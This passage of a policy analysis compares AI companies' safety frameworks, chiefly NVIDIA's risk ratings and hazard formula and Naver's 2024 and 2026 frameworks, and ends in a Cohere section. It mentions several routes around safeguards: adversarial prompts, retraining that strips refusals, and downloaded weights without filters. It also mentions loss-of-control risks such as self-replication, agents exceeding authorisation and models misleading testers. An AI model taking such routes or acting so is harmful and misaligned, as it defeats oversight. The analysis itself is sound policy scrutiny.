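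NVIDIA prescribes a risk assessment procedure, partly because its products vary so widely. It makes models for shop cameras, self-driving cars, drug discovery and robots as well as language models, and Simkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to prescribe particular safeguards for all of them. A preliminary assessment sorts products during design, and a detailed assessment then scores individual hazards and the effect of safeguards on them.

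### Rating a product from 1 to 5

In the preliminary assessment, a product gets separate ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and NVIDIA keeps the highest. These are the main entries, with the approval each level requires:

| Rating | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, recommendation, translation | Answers queries through an interface | Engineers document test results |
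| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval from the head of the business unit |
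| 5 | No entry | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee |

Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects objects in camera images. If a shop uses it to track stock, the model scores 1 for everything. If a hospital uses it to detect surgical instruments, it scores 3, because a mistake could injure a patient. If the shop lets the model act as an agent without anyone's approval, it scores 5 in the table, the same as the most capable general model.

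NVIDIA rates a system by its highest score for use, capability or autonomy, so two low scores can't offset a high one. The drawback is that several high scores count no more than one. A military system that scores 4 on all three gets the same rating as a shop's face scanner that scores 4 only for biometric identification.

General-purpose language models are hard to place in this table. A model with no intended industry gets the lowest rating for use, although anybody could put it to military use, so its overall rating usually depends on its capabilities. Text generation gets a 2, a wide variety of distinct capabilities gets a 4, and a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5. Simkin and colleagues put frontier models at 5 but don't explain how to tell distinct capabilities from undefined ones, so a team could argue for any of the three ratings for the same chatbot. A model rated 2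 needs no approval, a model rated 4 needs approval from the head of the business unit, who presumably also wants to sell the product, and a model rated 5 goes to an independent committee. Their example of such a committee is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, so "independent" seems to mean independent of the product team.

NVIDIA concedes that such a simple method has "known challenges around reliability", but still thinks it a better proxy for risk than the amount of computing used in training, the measure several laws use.

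The rating can change after release. If NVIDIA moved a product from transport to defence, for example, the rating would rise from 3 to 4, and the head of the business unit would have to approve the new version before it was released.

### Scoring a hazard from 1 to 64

The detailed assessment starts with a description of the product, including its operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. Engineers then look for hazards, using a repository that NVIDIA compiled from incident databases, market data and consultation. They score each hazard, choose safeguards and score the hazard again. NVIDIA records the results in model cards, the summaries that accompany its models.

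The score comes from this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Engineers pick a value for each of the five attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
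| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

Simkin and colleagues give one sample hazard, in which a user's adversarial prompt makes a model produce disinformation. They score it at 49 without showing the five values behind the score, and no combination of values can produce 49. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the two brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, which no pair of those numbers does. With a frequency of 3 or less, their product would have to exceed its maximum of 16. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64. The error is small, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper's only example against its formula.

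If the disinformation hazard instead has a high probability (4), permanent effects (2) and an instantaneous onset (2), and is a latent fault (2) with uniform predictability (1), its score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1), or 48. Simkin and colleagues apply three safeguards. A filter on toxic prompts lowers the frequency, a limit on requests per user slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. They put the remaining risk at 5.

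The formula can produce that result. If the frequency falls to 1, the onset becomes gradual (0.5) and the fault becomes merely hard to detect (1), the score is 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1), or 5. But with these safeguards, the score falls from 48 to 5 only if the filter cuts the frequency of disinformation from the highest level to the lowest. If the filter cut the frequency only to 2, the same two other changes would bring the score down to 10.

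All three safeguards also depend on NVIDIA running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the prompt filter and request limit, and controls the software that would add the watermark. For that user, the score goes back to 48. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are "fewer opportunities" to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded. They don't suggest a separate score for the downloaded version, which would be the obvious fix for a company that publishes its models.

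### A severity score with no measure of scale

NVIDIA's formula has the same form as one engineers have long used, which multiplies ratings for how often a fault occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. NVIDIA's definition of severity is unusual because it covers only how long a harm lasts and how quickly it arrives, not how many people are hurt or how much damage is done. The value closest to a measure of scale is "localised", which appears under predictability.

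This produces odd results for the dangers that safety frameworks mainly exist to address. An engineer might rate the risk of a model helping somebody start a pandemic as very low in probability (1), with permanent effects (2), a rapid onset (1) and a latent fault (2) that strikes at random (2), for a score of 12. For a chatbot that often invents references, the probability is high (4), the effect is transient (0.5), the onset is instantaneous (2), and the errors are hard to detect (1) and random (2), for a score of 30.

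Different values would change those scores, but a hazard of very low probability can never score more than 16, however many people it would kill. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tests, by contrast, an unlikely harm can still qualify if it is large and has a credible path.

Simkin and colleagues say that an individual score doesn't provide much insight and that the scores are for comparing models and types of risk. That makes the problem worse, because the missing scale mainly distorts comparisons. An engineer who used the scores to divide a limited testing budget would spend it on the invented references.

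NVIDIA also defines risk partly by whether people can control the hazard, but none of the five attributes measures control. Two harms that are equally frequent, long-lasting, fast, visible and predictable get the same score, even if people could stop one at once and nobody could stop the other.

The framework doesn't tie any score to a decision either. Simkin and colleagues say that a model's 1 to 5 rating correlates with the maximum permissible harm, but they don't say what that maximum is. An engineer who calculates a remaining risk of 20 can't tell from the framework whether to release the product.

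### How a rating can come down

NVIDIA has two rules on whether engineers may lower the initial 1 to 5 rating, and they are hard to reconcile. Simkin and colleagues first say that typical safeguards should not lower it. A self-driving car's perception software stays at 3 even if its perception is perfect and it has a backup, because the use is still dangerous. They later write that, "in contrast to what is noted above", restricting a model's use can lower its rating. If engineers evaluate a model rated 5 within a well-defined domain, then use technical controls to restrict it to that domain, its rating can fall to 4.

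The distinction makes some sense. Adding a backup sensor doesn't change what a car is for, but limiting a model to questions about tax forms in effect makes it a different product. But engineers would often enforce that limit by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and NVIDIA lists such filters among its ordinary safeguards. The same filter could leave the rating unchanged or lower it, depending on whether the team describes it as a safeguard or a restriction. Lowering the rating from 5 to 4 moves the decision from the committee to the head of the business unit, so a team has a reason to call the filter a restriction.

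A technical restriction also lasts only as long as NVIDIA controls the model. NVIDIA's licence can forbid certain uses of a downloaded model, but the people a safety framework is most meant to guard against will ignore those terms. The other signatories disagree more broadly about whether use is a good basis for rating a general model at all.

### Four hazards for frontier models

The hazard repository works for products with a known use, because it draws heavily on incidents that have already happened. For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues say, NVIDIA must also consider "speculative risks" and stress-test models against extreme but plausible scenarios. They name four hazards that such models may present:

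- Cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- CBRN risks, such as helping people develop and use weapons of mass destruction.
- Persuasion and manipulation, including influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values.
- Discrimination at scale, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination that AI systems make possible.

NVIDIA based the list on its own risk analysis and a literature review, and a footnote cites OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk. OpenAI's list of catastrophic risks that year was persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomous replication. NVIDIA lists the first three but has discrimination instead of replication. Discrimination fits a company that derives its hazards from "trustworthy AI" principles based on human rights and has customers that include banks and hospitals. Simkin and colleagues don't explain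 why replication is missing.

Autonomy is one of the three ratings in NVIDIA's framework. It measures how much freedom a product has to act, whereas Magic's replication threshold measures what a model could do if given that freedom. A very capable model that only answers queries gets a 1 for autonomy, even if it could copy itself across servers when given the tools. NVIDIA might still identify the risk through the capability rating, but a rating of 5 only leads to a detailed assessment and committee review, and replication is not among the hazards listed for reviewers to check.

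NVIDIA leaves out AI R&D. No entry in the rating table mentions a model that can do machine learning research, and a repository built largely from past incidents would be unlikely to contain one. Simkin and colleagues don't explain the omission. They could have said, as G42 could have, that the company's models were too weak for it to matter. That can't be the whole reason, though, because they listed CBRN weapons while stating that NVIDIA was not building frontier models.

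NVIDIA's coverage of biology also has a gap, because it names CBRN risks only for frontier models, while G42's threshold covers specialised biological design tools. NVIDIA's rating table gives both molecule discovery and healthcare a 3. NVIDIA publishes biological design models, including the open model CodonFM 5B, which it promotes for designing new therapies. Such a model would probably get a 3, and a release with that rating doesn't need a manager's approval.

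The tests that Simkin and colleagues suggest vary a lot in how well they fit the hazards. WMDP, which G42 also uses, measures knowledge related to weapons, and BBQ and BOLD measure bias in language models. For false or misleading content they propose TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE, but GLUE measures general language understanding, and none of the three measures whether a model can change people's minds. For cyber offence they suggest adapting MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, although G42 had already chosen Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. To detect unintended capabilities they suggest adapting ARC, but their link leads to a set of school science questions.

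NVIDIA admits that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks, and plans to supplement them with red-teaming and with Garak, its open tool for scanning language models for known weaknesses. It gives Garak the highest priority before a release. Garak provides a repeatable check, but it measures how easily users can push a model into bad behaviour rather than how much harm the model could do.

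If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, NVIDIA will at first limit access to its weights to essential staff and tighten security. It will also restrict customers from retraining such models in NVIDIA's software without safeguards, because retraining can remove a model's refusals. Separate risk teams can intervene in development and launch decisions, and NVIDIA mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". METR counts this as a condition for halting development, which seems generous because NVIDIA doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. METR finds no equivalent for halting deployment. As a last resort, NVIDIA would withdraw a model from the market or delete it, but neither step would affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

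### Nemotron and the meaning of "frontier"

Simkin and colleagues state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The definition in the Seoul commitments also includes models that only match the most advanced ones. Under NVIDIA's definition, a model is a frontier model only while no competitor's model matches it.

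NVIDIA has since used the word "frontier" much more freely. On 16 March 2026, it launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI developers that aims to build "open frontier models" (NVIDIA, 2026). The eight founding members included Mistral AI, Perplexity, Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab. For the coalition's first project, Mistral AI and NVIDIA would develop a base model for the Nemotron 4 family.

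On 4 June, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it called a "frontier smart model". It is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. NVIDIA published the weights, datasets and training recipes. Naver Cloud joined the coalition the same day and was already training its next HyperCLOVA X model with Ultra's architecture and Nemotron data.

Nemotron 4 is larger still. People on the project told The Information in August that the goal was to challenge the top open-source models, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks.

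The 2025 statement may still be true under its own definition, since challenging the best open models is a lower bar than surpassing every existing model, and companies use "frontier" loosely in press releases. But the definition is too narrow to be useful if it lets NVIDIA lead a coalition for "open frontier models" without developing a frontier model. The four hazards and the extra security apply to frontier models, so under a strict reading neither would apply to a Nemotron model that only equalled its strongest rival.

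The rating table leads to a different answer. Simkin and colleagues treat a model rated 5 as a frontier model, and give a 5 for a wide variety of undefined capabilities or for high autonomy. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large general-purpose model that NVIDIA built to run agents, could reasonably be rated 5 on capabilities alone. On this reading, it should have had a detailed assessment and a decision by the ethics committee. NVIDIA announced the model without mentioning a rating, so outsiders can't tell which reading the company followed.

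Ultra's design also conflicts with one of the framework's main safeguards. To make hazards more predictable, Simkin and colleagues suggest restricting functions such as self-assigned goals, long tasks, function calls and web browsing. NVIDIA trained Ultra on records of agents at work so that it could plan, call tools and keep working on long coding and research tasks. Companies that planned to use it included CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and other customers.

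NVIDIA has moved the restrictions into the software around the model. Its OpenShell runtime isolates agents and enforces a customer's rules, and its recommended design for agent workspaces requires human approval for consequential actions. This is a reasonable way to protect a business from its own agents, but someone who downloads Ultra to attack a business has no reason to install the software.

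### New risk guidance, but no revised framework

NVIDIA does not appear to have revised the framework since August 2025, but it has since published guidance for companies that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026, with a shared list of risks, tests for them and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the guidance urges organisations to verify where a model came from before testing it and to add their own safety controls.

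On 1 December NVIDIA followed this with Model Risk Bench, tools for finding and reducing a model's risks. In *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026) lists cybersecurity, bias and data protection among the risks the tools cover, and names Microsoft, Hugging Face, MITRE, Cisco and Scale AI among the contributors.

These tools are for companies deciding whether to deploy a model. They may well make deployments safer, but the Seoul commitments concern what a developer does before it publishes a model, and the tools don't commit NVIDIA to anything at that stage.

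Some of this work addresses the weakness in the disinformation example, where every safeguard was outside the model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes further training for smaller Nemotron models in four areas from the October guidance: adversarial misuse, profiling people by guessed traits, wasteful output and overreliance. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation, points out that on a closed network there is no filter between the user and the model, so the model itself has to recognise dangerous requests.

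To test for misuse, NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety and 500 harmless prompts that looked similar. When the model reasoned before answering, training cut its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is better, but raised its score for refusing harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%. With reasoning off, training cut the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1. That is still higher than the 25.8 the model scored with reasoning on before training, and anyone who downloads the weights can turn reasoning off.

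The profiling result is relevant to discrimination, the hazard that sets NVIDIA's list apart. After training that took the equivalent of 27 hours on a single chip, another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 59% of requests to profile people inappropriately, up from 8%, and still completed almost all the lawful versions of the same tasks. That is a large improvement for so little computing, but the model still did not refuse about two in five such requests at the first attempt.

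### Whether California requires a framework

NVIDIA's framework began as a voluntary document, but since 1 January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required "large frontier developers" to publish one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a developer qualifies if it has trained or is training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

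NVIDIA's revenue is hundreds of times the law's threshold, so whether the law applies depends on how much computing the company uses to train a model. NVIDIA didn't disclose that amount when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it can be roughly estimated. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token of training text. If all of Ultra's 550 billion parameters were active for every token, NVIDIA would need about 30 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Since only some are active, it would need several times more, which is probably more text than developers use for initial training. The law also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, which is harder to estimate from outside.

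Nemotron 3 Ultra was therefore probably below the threshold, and SB 53 probably did not require NVIDIA to have a framework when it released the model. It is less clear whether Nemotron 4 will be below it too. A trillion parameters would roughly double the compute per token if the same share were active, and more reinforcement learning could add substantially to the total. The threshold may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

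If a Nemotron model did bring NVIDIA under the law, the company would have to change its August 2025 document substantially. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. NVIDIA rates products and scores hazards, but it sets no level of ability in biology or hacking that would require action. NVIDIA would also have to comply with whatever it published.

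SB 53 would still leave NVIDIA plenty of room to decide how to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the law as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. NVIDIA would come under it because of the amount of computing it had used, the measure that Simkin and colleagues rejected as a proxy for risk. Their own definition depends on whether a model is better than every other, which is harder for outsiders to check and much easier for a company behind the leaders to avoid meeting.

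## Naver: from loss of control and misuse to harms in its services

Naver's first framework, from June 2024, covered loss of control and misuse. Its second, from July 2026, covers harms that Naver's AI services might do to users and the public, and does not list loss of control. Naver now rates a product mainly by where and how widely people use it, which brings its approach closer to NVIDIA's.

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, said at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that the company would unveil its first framework the following month, according to asiae.co.kr's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Naver published it on 17 June. The company already had AI ethics principles, from 2021, and an internal consultation process, from 2022, for checking its services against them.

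### The two risks of 2024

In the English text of its framework, Naver (2024) defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which it said goes far beyond the effects of present-day automation. It defined misuse as developing "hazardous biochemical weapons" with AI, or otherwise using a system against its original purpose.

Naver (2024) explained its thinking about loss of control more fully in Korean than in English. In Korean, it wrote that the risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, but that some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. Naver said it would keep checking for the risk because of that public concern. In English, it wrote only that it took the risk seriously, so Korean readers got a less worried explanation of why Naver included it.

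The Korean text also describes misuse as a danger however advanced a system is, whereas Magic and G42 set capability thresholds on the assumption that the danger depends on capability. If it doesn't, no capability level can serve as a threshold, and a company has to look at the field of use instead. This may be why Naver set no capability thresholds. Its view is reasonable for scams, which quite weak models can write convincingly, but much less so for biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections against those in 2025 because their models were becoming more capable.

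Two months after the framework, Naver (2024) described the risks somewhat differently in a blog post on its approach to AI safety. It added a third type, technological limitations, which covers false answers, biased training data and hate speech. Its examples of misuse were disinformation and scams rather than weapons. It also wrote that people might lose control by giving AI too much power or leaving decisions entirely to it. That could happen gradually and with people's consent, so a company would need different tests for it than for the systems that "spiral out of human control" in the English framework.

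### What the scale measured

Naver dealt with loss of control through a "risk assessment scale" with three levels: hyperscale AI, frontier AI (the most capable systems that exist or will arrive in the next few years) and future AI. Naver would assess frontier systems every three months, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Because performance usually grows with size, Naver could use the amount of computing in training as an indicator of performance. It put off deciding how to assess future AI until its abilities became clearer.

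The timetable was demanding, with assessments twice as often as METR's template requires. But the scale only set when Naver's staff would assess a model. Naver promised to look for "signs of alarm" without naming any, and it specified no tests or abilities to check. "Severe disempowerment" is the final outcome, and an assessment that detected it would come far too late. Staff would need earlier signs, such as a model being able to copy itself to other servers, which Magic's replication threshold describes, or misleading the people testing it.

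Naver also didn't say what it would do if it found one. Its rules for delaying or withholding a system were in the misuse matrix. A worrying result could have gone from the Future AI Center, where different teams discussed risks, to a risk management working group and then to the board, which would have had to decide without any criterion agreed in advance.

The sixfold rule also had problems. A sixfold rise in performance has no clear meaning on most tests, since a model that already scores 50% can't improve sixfold. Training compute gives a definite number, but it rarely grows sixfold within three months. Sixfold growth every quarter would multiply it by almost 1,300 in a year. The rule would therefore have mattered mainly when Naver jumped to a much larger model.

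It would also have missed models that improved through better methods. With a training method as efficient as Magic's 2026 method, Naver could have trained a far stronger model with no more compute than before. METR's template avoids this problem by counting effective compute.

It was unclear whether the timetable applied to Naver's own models. The English version sets no assessment cycle for hyperscale AI, and in the August 2024 post Naver called its main model family, HyperCLOVA X, both a frontier AI model and the world's third hyperscale generative model in the same sentence. By the time Naver published its second framework, HyperCLOVA X would have been due for eight quarterly assessments if it counted as a frontier model, and none if it counted as hyperscale. Naver hadn't promised to publish the results, so outsiders had no way to check.

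### The 2024 misuse matrix

For misuse, Naver asked whether a system was for general use or for a special field, and how much it needed safety guardrails. The answers led to four outcomes:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: release it and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold it until Naver has added safety measures |
| Special purpose | Risk identified: open it only to authorised users | High risk: do not release it |

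Naver could release a shopping assistant that needed few guardrails immediately and then monitor it. It would hold back a chatbot that readily wrote scams until it had fixed the problem. It would release a specialist research tool only to qualified people, even if the tool needed few other protections. Naver thought a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails might exist "in theory", and would not release it.

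Naver's example of a special field in English is "biochemical weaponization", which, read literally, suggests that Naver might offer a weapons tool to authorised users. The Korean example is the development of biochemical materials, which is ordinary work in a pharmaceutical laboratory. Naver's English press release also uses the Korean example, so that is almost certainly what Naver meant.

On that reading, the matrix handled specialist tools better than G42's framework does. Naver would control who could use a biological tool and suppress specialist abilities in its general models. NTI's tiers of access for biological tools are similar.

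Naver told its teams to work out the probability of risks across a system's whole life, but didn't say what made the need for guardrails high. Two teams could have put the same chatbot in different cells of the matrix, and one would have released it while the other held it back. Naver was also inconsistent about the strictest outcome. The matrix forbids release, but the press release describes only a delay, in which systems that need extensive safety measures wait, "regardless of their intended use", until Naver has reduced the risk.

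Most of the safety work that Naver described in 2024 addressed neither loss of control nor misuse, its two main risks. It used three of its own datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, to reduce bias in HyperCLOVA X and improve its answers to sensitive social questions in Korean. In April 2024 it took part in a public red-teaming challenge on seven kinds of failure, including disinformation, discrimination and illegal content. Of the seven, cyberattacks came closest to the severe risks in other companies' frameworks. The blog post mentions regular testing in 14 areas, such as hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement.

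Naver argued that safety depends partly on culture, so a company has to train and test models on local data. It also planned to help other countries build benchmarks for their own risks. The argument is a good one for bias, since an American test may well miss a Korean stereotype, but it doesn't extend to biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen work equally well in any country. Naver's practical experience was mostly with harms that vary from place to place, and its second framework is much closer to that experience than the first.

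Naver's first framework attracted some outside interest. According to asiae.co.kr's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio... Strengthening Cooperation for 'Safe AI'*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a meeting with Naver in late 2024 because the company was applying safety systems in actual development.

### Nine kinds of harm in version 2.0

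Naver published version 2.0 on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. Naver (2026) names three groups to protect: users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". It also names three values to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Combining each group with each value gives nine kinds of risk.

Naver's grid contains only these headings. The examples below illustrate what each cell could plausibly cover:

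| | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | Dangerous medical advice | Help with a weapon | No obvious case |
| Economic value | A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing | Fraud against people who never used the service | AI summaries that cost websites their visitors |
| Unjust discrimination | Worse answers for some groups of users | Content that spreads a stereotype | A ranking that unfairly favours some sellers |

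Naver doesn't define the ecosystem, which presumably includes the merchants, publishers and advertisers who depend on its platforms. It also doesn't explain how the first value, life and body, could apply to an ecosystem. Its description of that value covers only users and the public, so the cell that pairs it with the ecosystem seems to be there only to complete the nine-cell grid.

The three values are meant to summarise the ethics principles on Naver's website, but they match only partly. Non-discrimination and physical safety appear in both. Privacy is one of the principles but has no row in the grid, although a leak of personal data is one of the more likely harms from a service that reads people's messages or purchases. Naver has a separate privacy programme that may cover this. Economic value has a row but no principle of its own, and it is a fitting addition for a company that runs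 shops, advertising and payments.

The grid helps teams think about people who never chose to use a service, whom a list of model abilities can easily miss. It includes both a clumsy purchase and a pandemic but, like NVIDIA's formula, does not distinguish harms by scale, so it is less useful for deciding what matters most.

### The impact matrix and the AI Basic Act

Naver uses a second matrix to decide how much care a service needs. It first separates a "special domain" from general ones, then considers how strongly the service could affect the protected groups and values. For general services, it also considers how widely people will use them.

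| Service | Rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets safety measures in advance to suit the service |
| General domain, broad use and high expected impact | Notable risk | Sets safety measures in advance, allowing for many different uses |
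| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Sets safety measures, then responds to problems and improves after launch |

Naver defines the special domain as the areas where "High-Impact AI" is in use, but doesn't list them. The term comes from South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act applies the term to systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in specified fields, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loan decisions.

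Borrowing the legal category lets lawyers and engineers work from the same list, and Naver can't quietly narrow it. But the Act's list covers decisions and infrastructure that ordinary people depend on. It doesn't include developing biochemical materials, which was Naver's example of a special field in 2024. A tool for that work would probably now count as general unless it belonged to healthcare. If a team also judged its use narrow and its impact low, the tool would get the lightest treatment in the matrix, whereas in 2024 Naver would have opened it only to authorised users.

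The Act also imposes separate safety duties on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. In 2024, Naver used training compute to decide when to check for loss of control, so it could have kept a similar measure and tied it to the law. Instead, it took up the part of the Act that concerns use. Naver's promise to give clear notice when people could mistake AI output for real content also resembles a duty in the Act.

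The highest rating in Naver's 2024 matrix meant no release, but in version 2.0 it means an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Although Naver says it will use its safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, it doesn't give those standards or say that it would hold back a service that failed. The 2024 matrix met the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous to release, at least for misuse, and version 2.0 has no equivalent.

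In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center, which guides the service teams that apply the framework, and the board makes the final decisions. Naver also rebuilt its 2022 consultation process to cover safety as well as ethics, as it had said in 2024 it would. The new process, CHEC 2.0, follows a service from planning to evaluation after launch, so teams are much more likely to use the framework than if it were a separate document.

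### What Naver dropped, and its reasons

Naver presents the nine kinds of risk in version 2.0 as "building on the misuse risks" of the earlier framework, which also covered loss of control. Version 2.0 doesn't mention loss of control, human disempowerment, biochemical weapons or the quarterly assessment, and Naver doesn't say that it removed them.

Biochemical weapons and loss of control are both absent, but a team could still place biochemical weapons in the cell for the life and physical safety of members of society, if it thought of them. Loss of control fits less well, because an AI system could gradually take over people's decisions without injuring them, costing them money or discriminating against them. Such a system would fall outside all nine cells. To cover it, Naver would need a fourth value, such as people's ability to direct the systems they use.

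Naver gives three reasons for the new version. First, it is building AI into its existing services, an approach it calls "On-Service AI", and the same model can pose different risks in different services. Second, services now often combine several models, some from other companies, so reviewing each model alone can miss problems that arise from the combination. Third, policy and regulation have changed, chiefly with the AI Basic Act.

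These are good reasons to assess services as well as models. A company that buys a model has limited control over its training but a lot over what it connects the model to. But these reasons don't explain why Naver stopped listing a risk of the models themselves. It still trains HyperCLOVA X, now with the architecture of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA built to run agents.

Naver's business strategy may explain more. In the days before the launch, *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee So-Hyun, 2026) reported that the company was combining its own service assets rather than competing with the global technology giants on general-purpose models. A company that doesn't expect to build the most capable model has less reason to look for dangers that only such a model would pose. Naver doesn't make this argument in the framework, although it would have been a fair one to make. The signatories disagree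 on whether companies in its position should cover loss of control anyway.

The omission is hardest to defend for agents, which act for a user instead of only answering. Naver already has a shopping agent and plans others for specific fields. It acknowledges on the last page of version 2.0 that services increasingly "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users", and says it will examine risks that need defining. An agent that goes beyond what its user authorised is a small, everyday case of lost control. G42 at least named autonomous operation as a possible addition. Naver had a category for loss of control in 2024 and will now have to create a new one.

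### The response to version 2.0

News reports mostly repeated Naver's own account. Lee So-Hyun (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, described version 2.0 as a move from a single standard centred on performance to one that includes context, use and impact. That overstates the change, because only the old scale was based on performance, and the misuse matrix already took a system's purpose into account. Lee also wrote that Naver unveiled its first framework at the Seoul summit, but Naver only promised one there.

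Naver applied the new process to AI Tab, a search assistant it launched in June 2026, and reviewed it at each stage from design to release. It plans to extend AI Tab to property and health services later in the year. The health service could be an early test of the special domain, because answering medical questions is close to the line between general information and healthcare.

In September Naver published a progress report on how it was applying the framework in actual services, according to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026). By then it had divided the risks into 110 items and carried out 10,000 checks, according to *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (이데일리, 2026), which named search, shopping and weather as services where the same model carries different risks. This is far more detail than the nine headings give, and probably more than most of the smaller signatories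 have. But a list of everyday service harms would also produce a high count, and a serious test for help with a pathogen would add only one item.

In October, *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) compared Naver's self-run system with the outside evaluations that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have introduced, and concluded that Naver was moving in the same direction as the global companies. That is true of Naver's attention to services and agents, but its own staff run the evaluations, and it promises only to seek advice from independent experts. Naver's removal of loss of control from the risks it covers seems to have drawn little public comment.

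### Whether the 2024 framework still applies

Naver has not said outright whether the 2024 framework is still in force. The English document was still on its corporate website in mid-August 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. It lists the AI Safety Center, created in March 2026, as its manager, so Naver must have reissued the file since then. The web version (Naver, 2024), on the site of Naver's AI brand CLOVA, was still up in late July 2026, also with no notice of withdrawal.

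The rest of the evidence suggests that version 2.0 replaced the 2024 framework. The AI safety page on Naver's corporate site presents and links to only version 2.0. Naver now calls the 2024 framework "ASF Beta", a label it did not use when it published the document, and describes it in the past tense. Each document is also described as the company's framework for AI risks that concern society, but the two use different matrices to rate those risks. A team could not follow both consistently, because the 2024 matrix forbids some releases that version 2.0 would allow after an assessment.

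The 2024 framework is probably no longer in force, and the quarterly checks probably ended with it, if Naver ever carried them out. The reissue casts some doubt on this, since companies don't usually put a new department's name on a document they are about to abandon. Most likely, the new center took over all of Naver's safety documents in the spring and nobody marked the old one as superseded in July. Until Naver does so, a reader who finds the 2024 file first may believe that the company checks its best models for loss of control every three months.

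## Cohere, Samsung, IBM and the signatories without a framework

In 2026, Naver shifted its focus to harms from everyday services without explaining why it had dropped loss of control. Cohere had already focused on everyday harms in February 2025 and openly argued for leaving out more extreme ones.

### Harms that business customers meet

Cohere's customers use its models to summarise legal agreements, answer questions about company policy and run customer support. Cohere (2025) identifies harms that are likely given the strengths and weaknesses of language models, and sorts them into two categories. Malicious use includes seeking help with cybercrime or sexual material involving children. Harmful outputs occur in ordinary use, for example when an inaccurate answer hurts a person or group.

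Cohere then judges how likely and how severe each harm would be in the place where a customer runs the model. It gives four examples:

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
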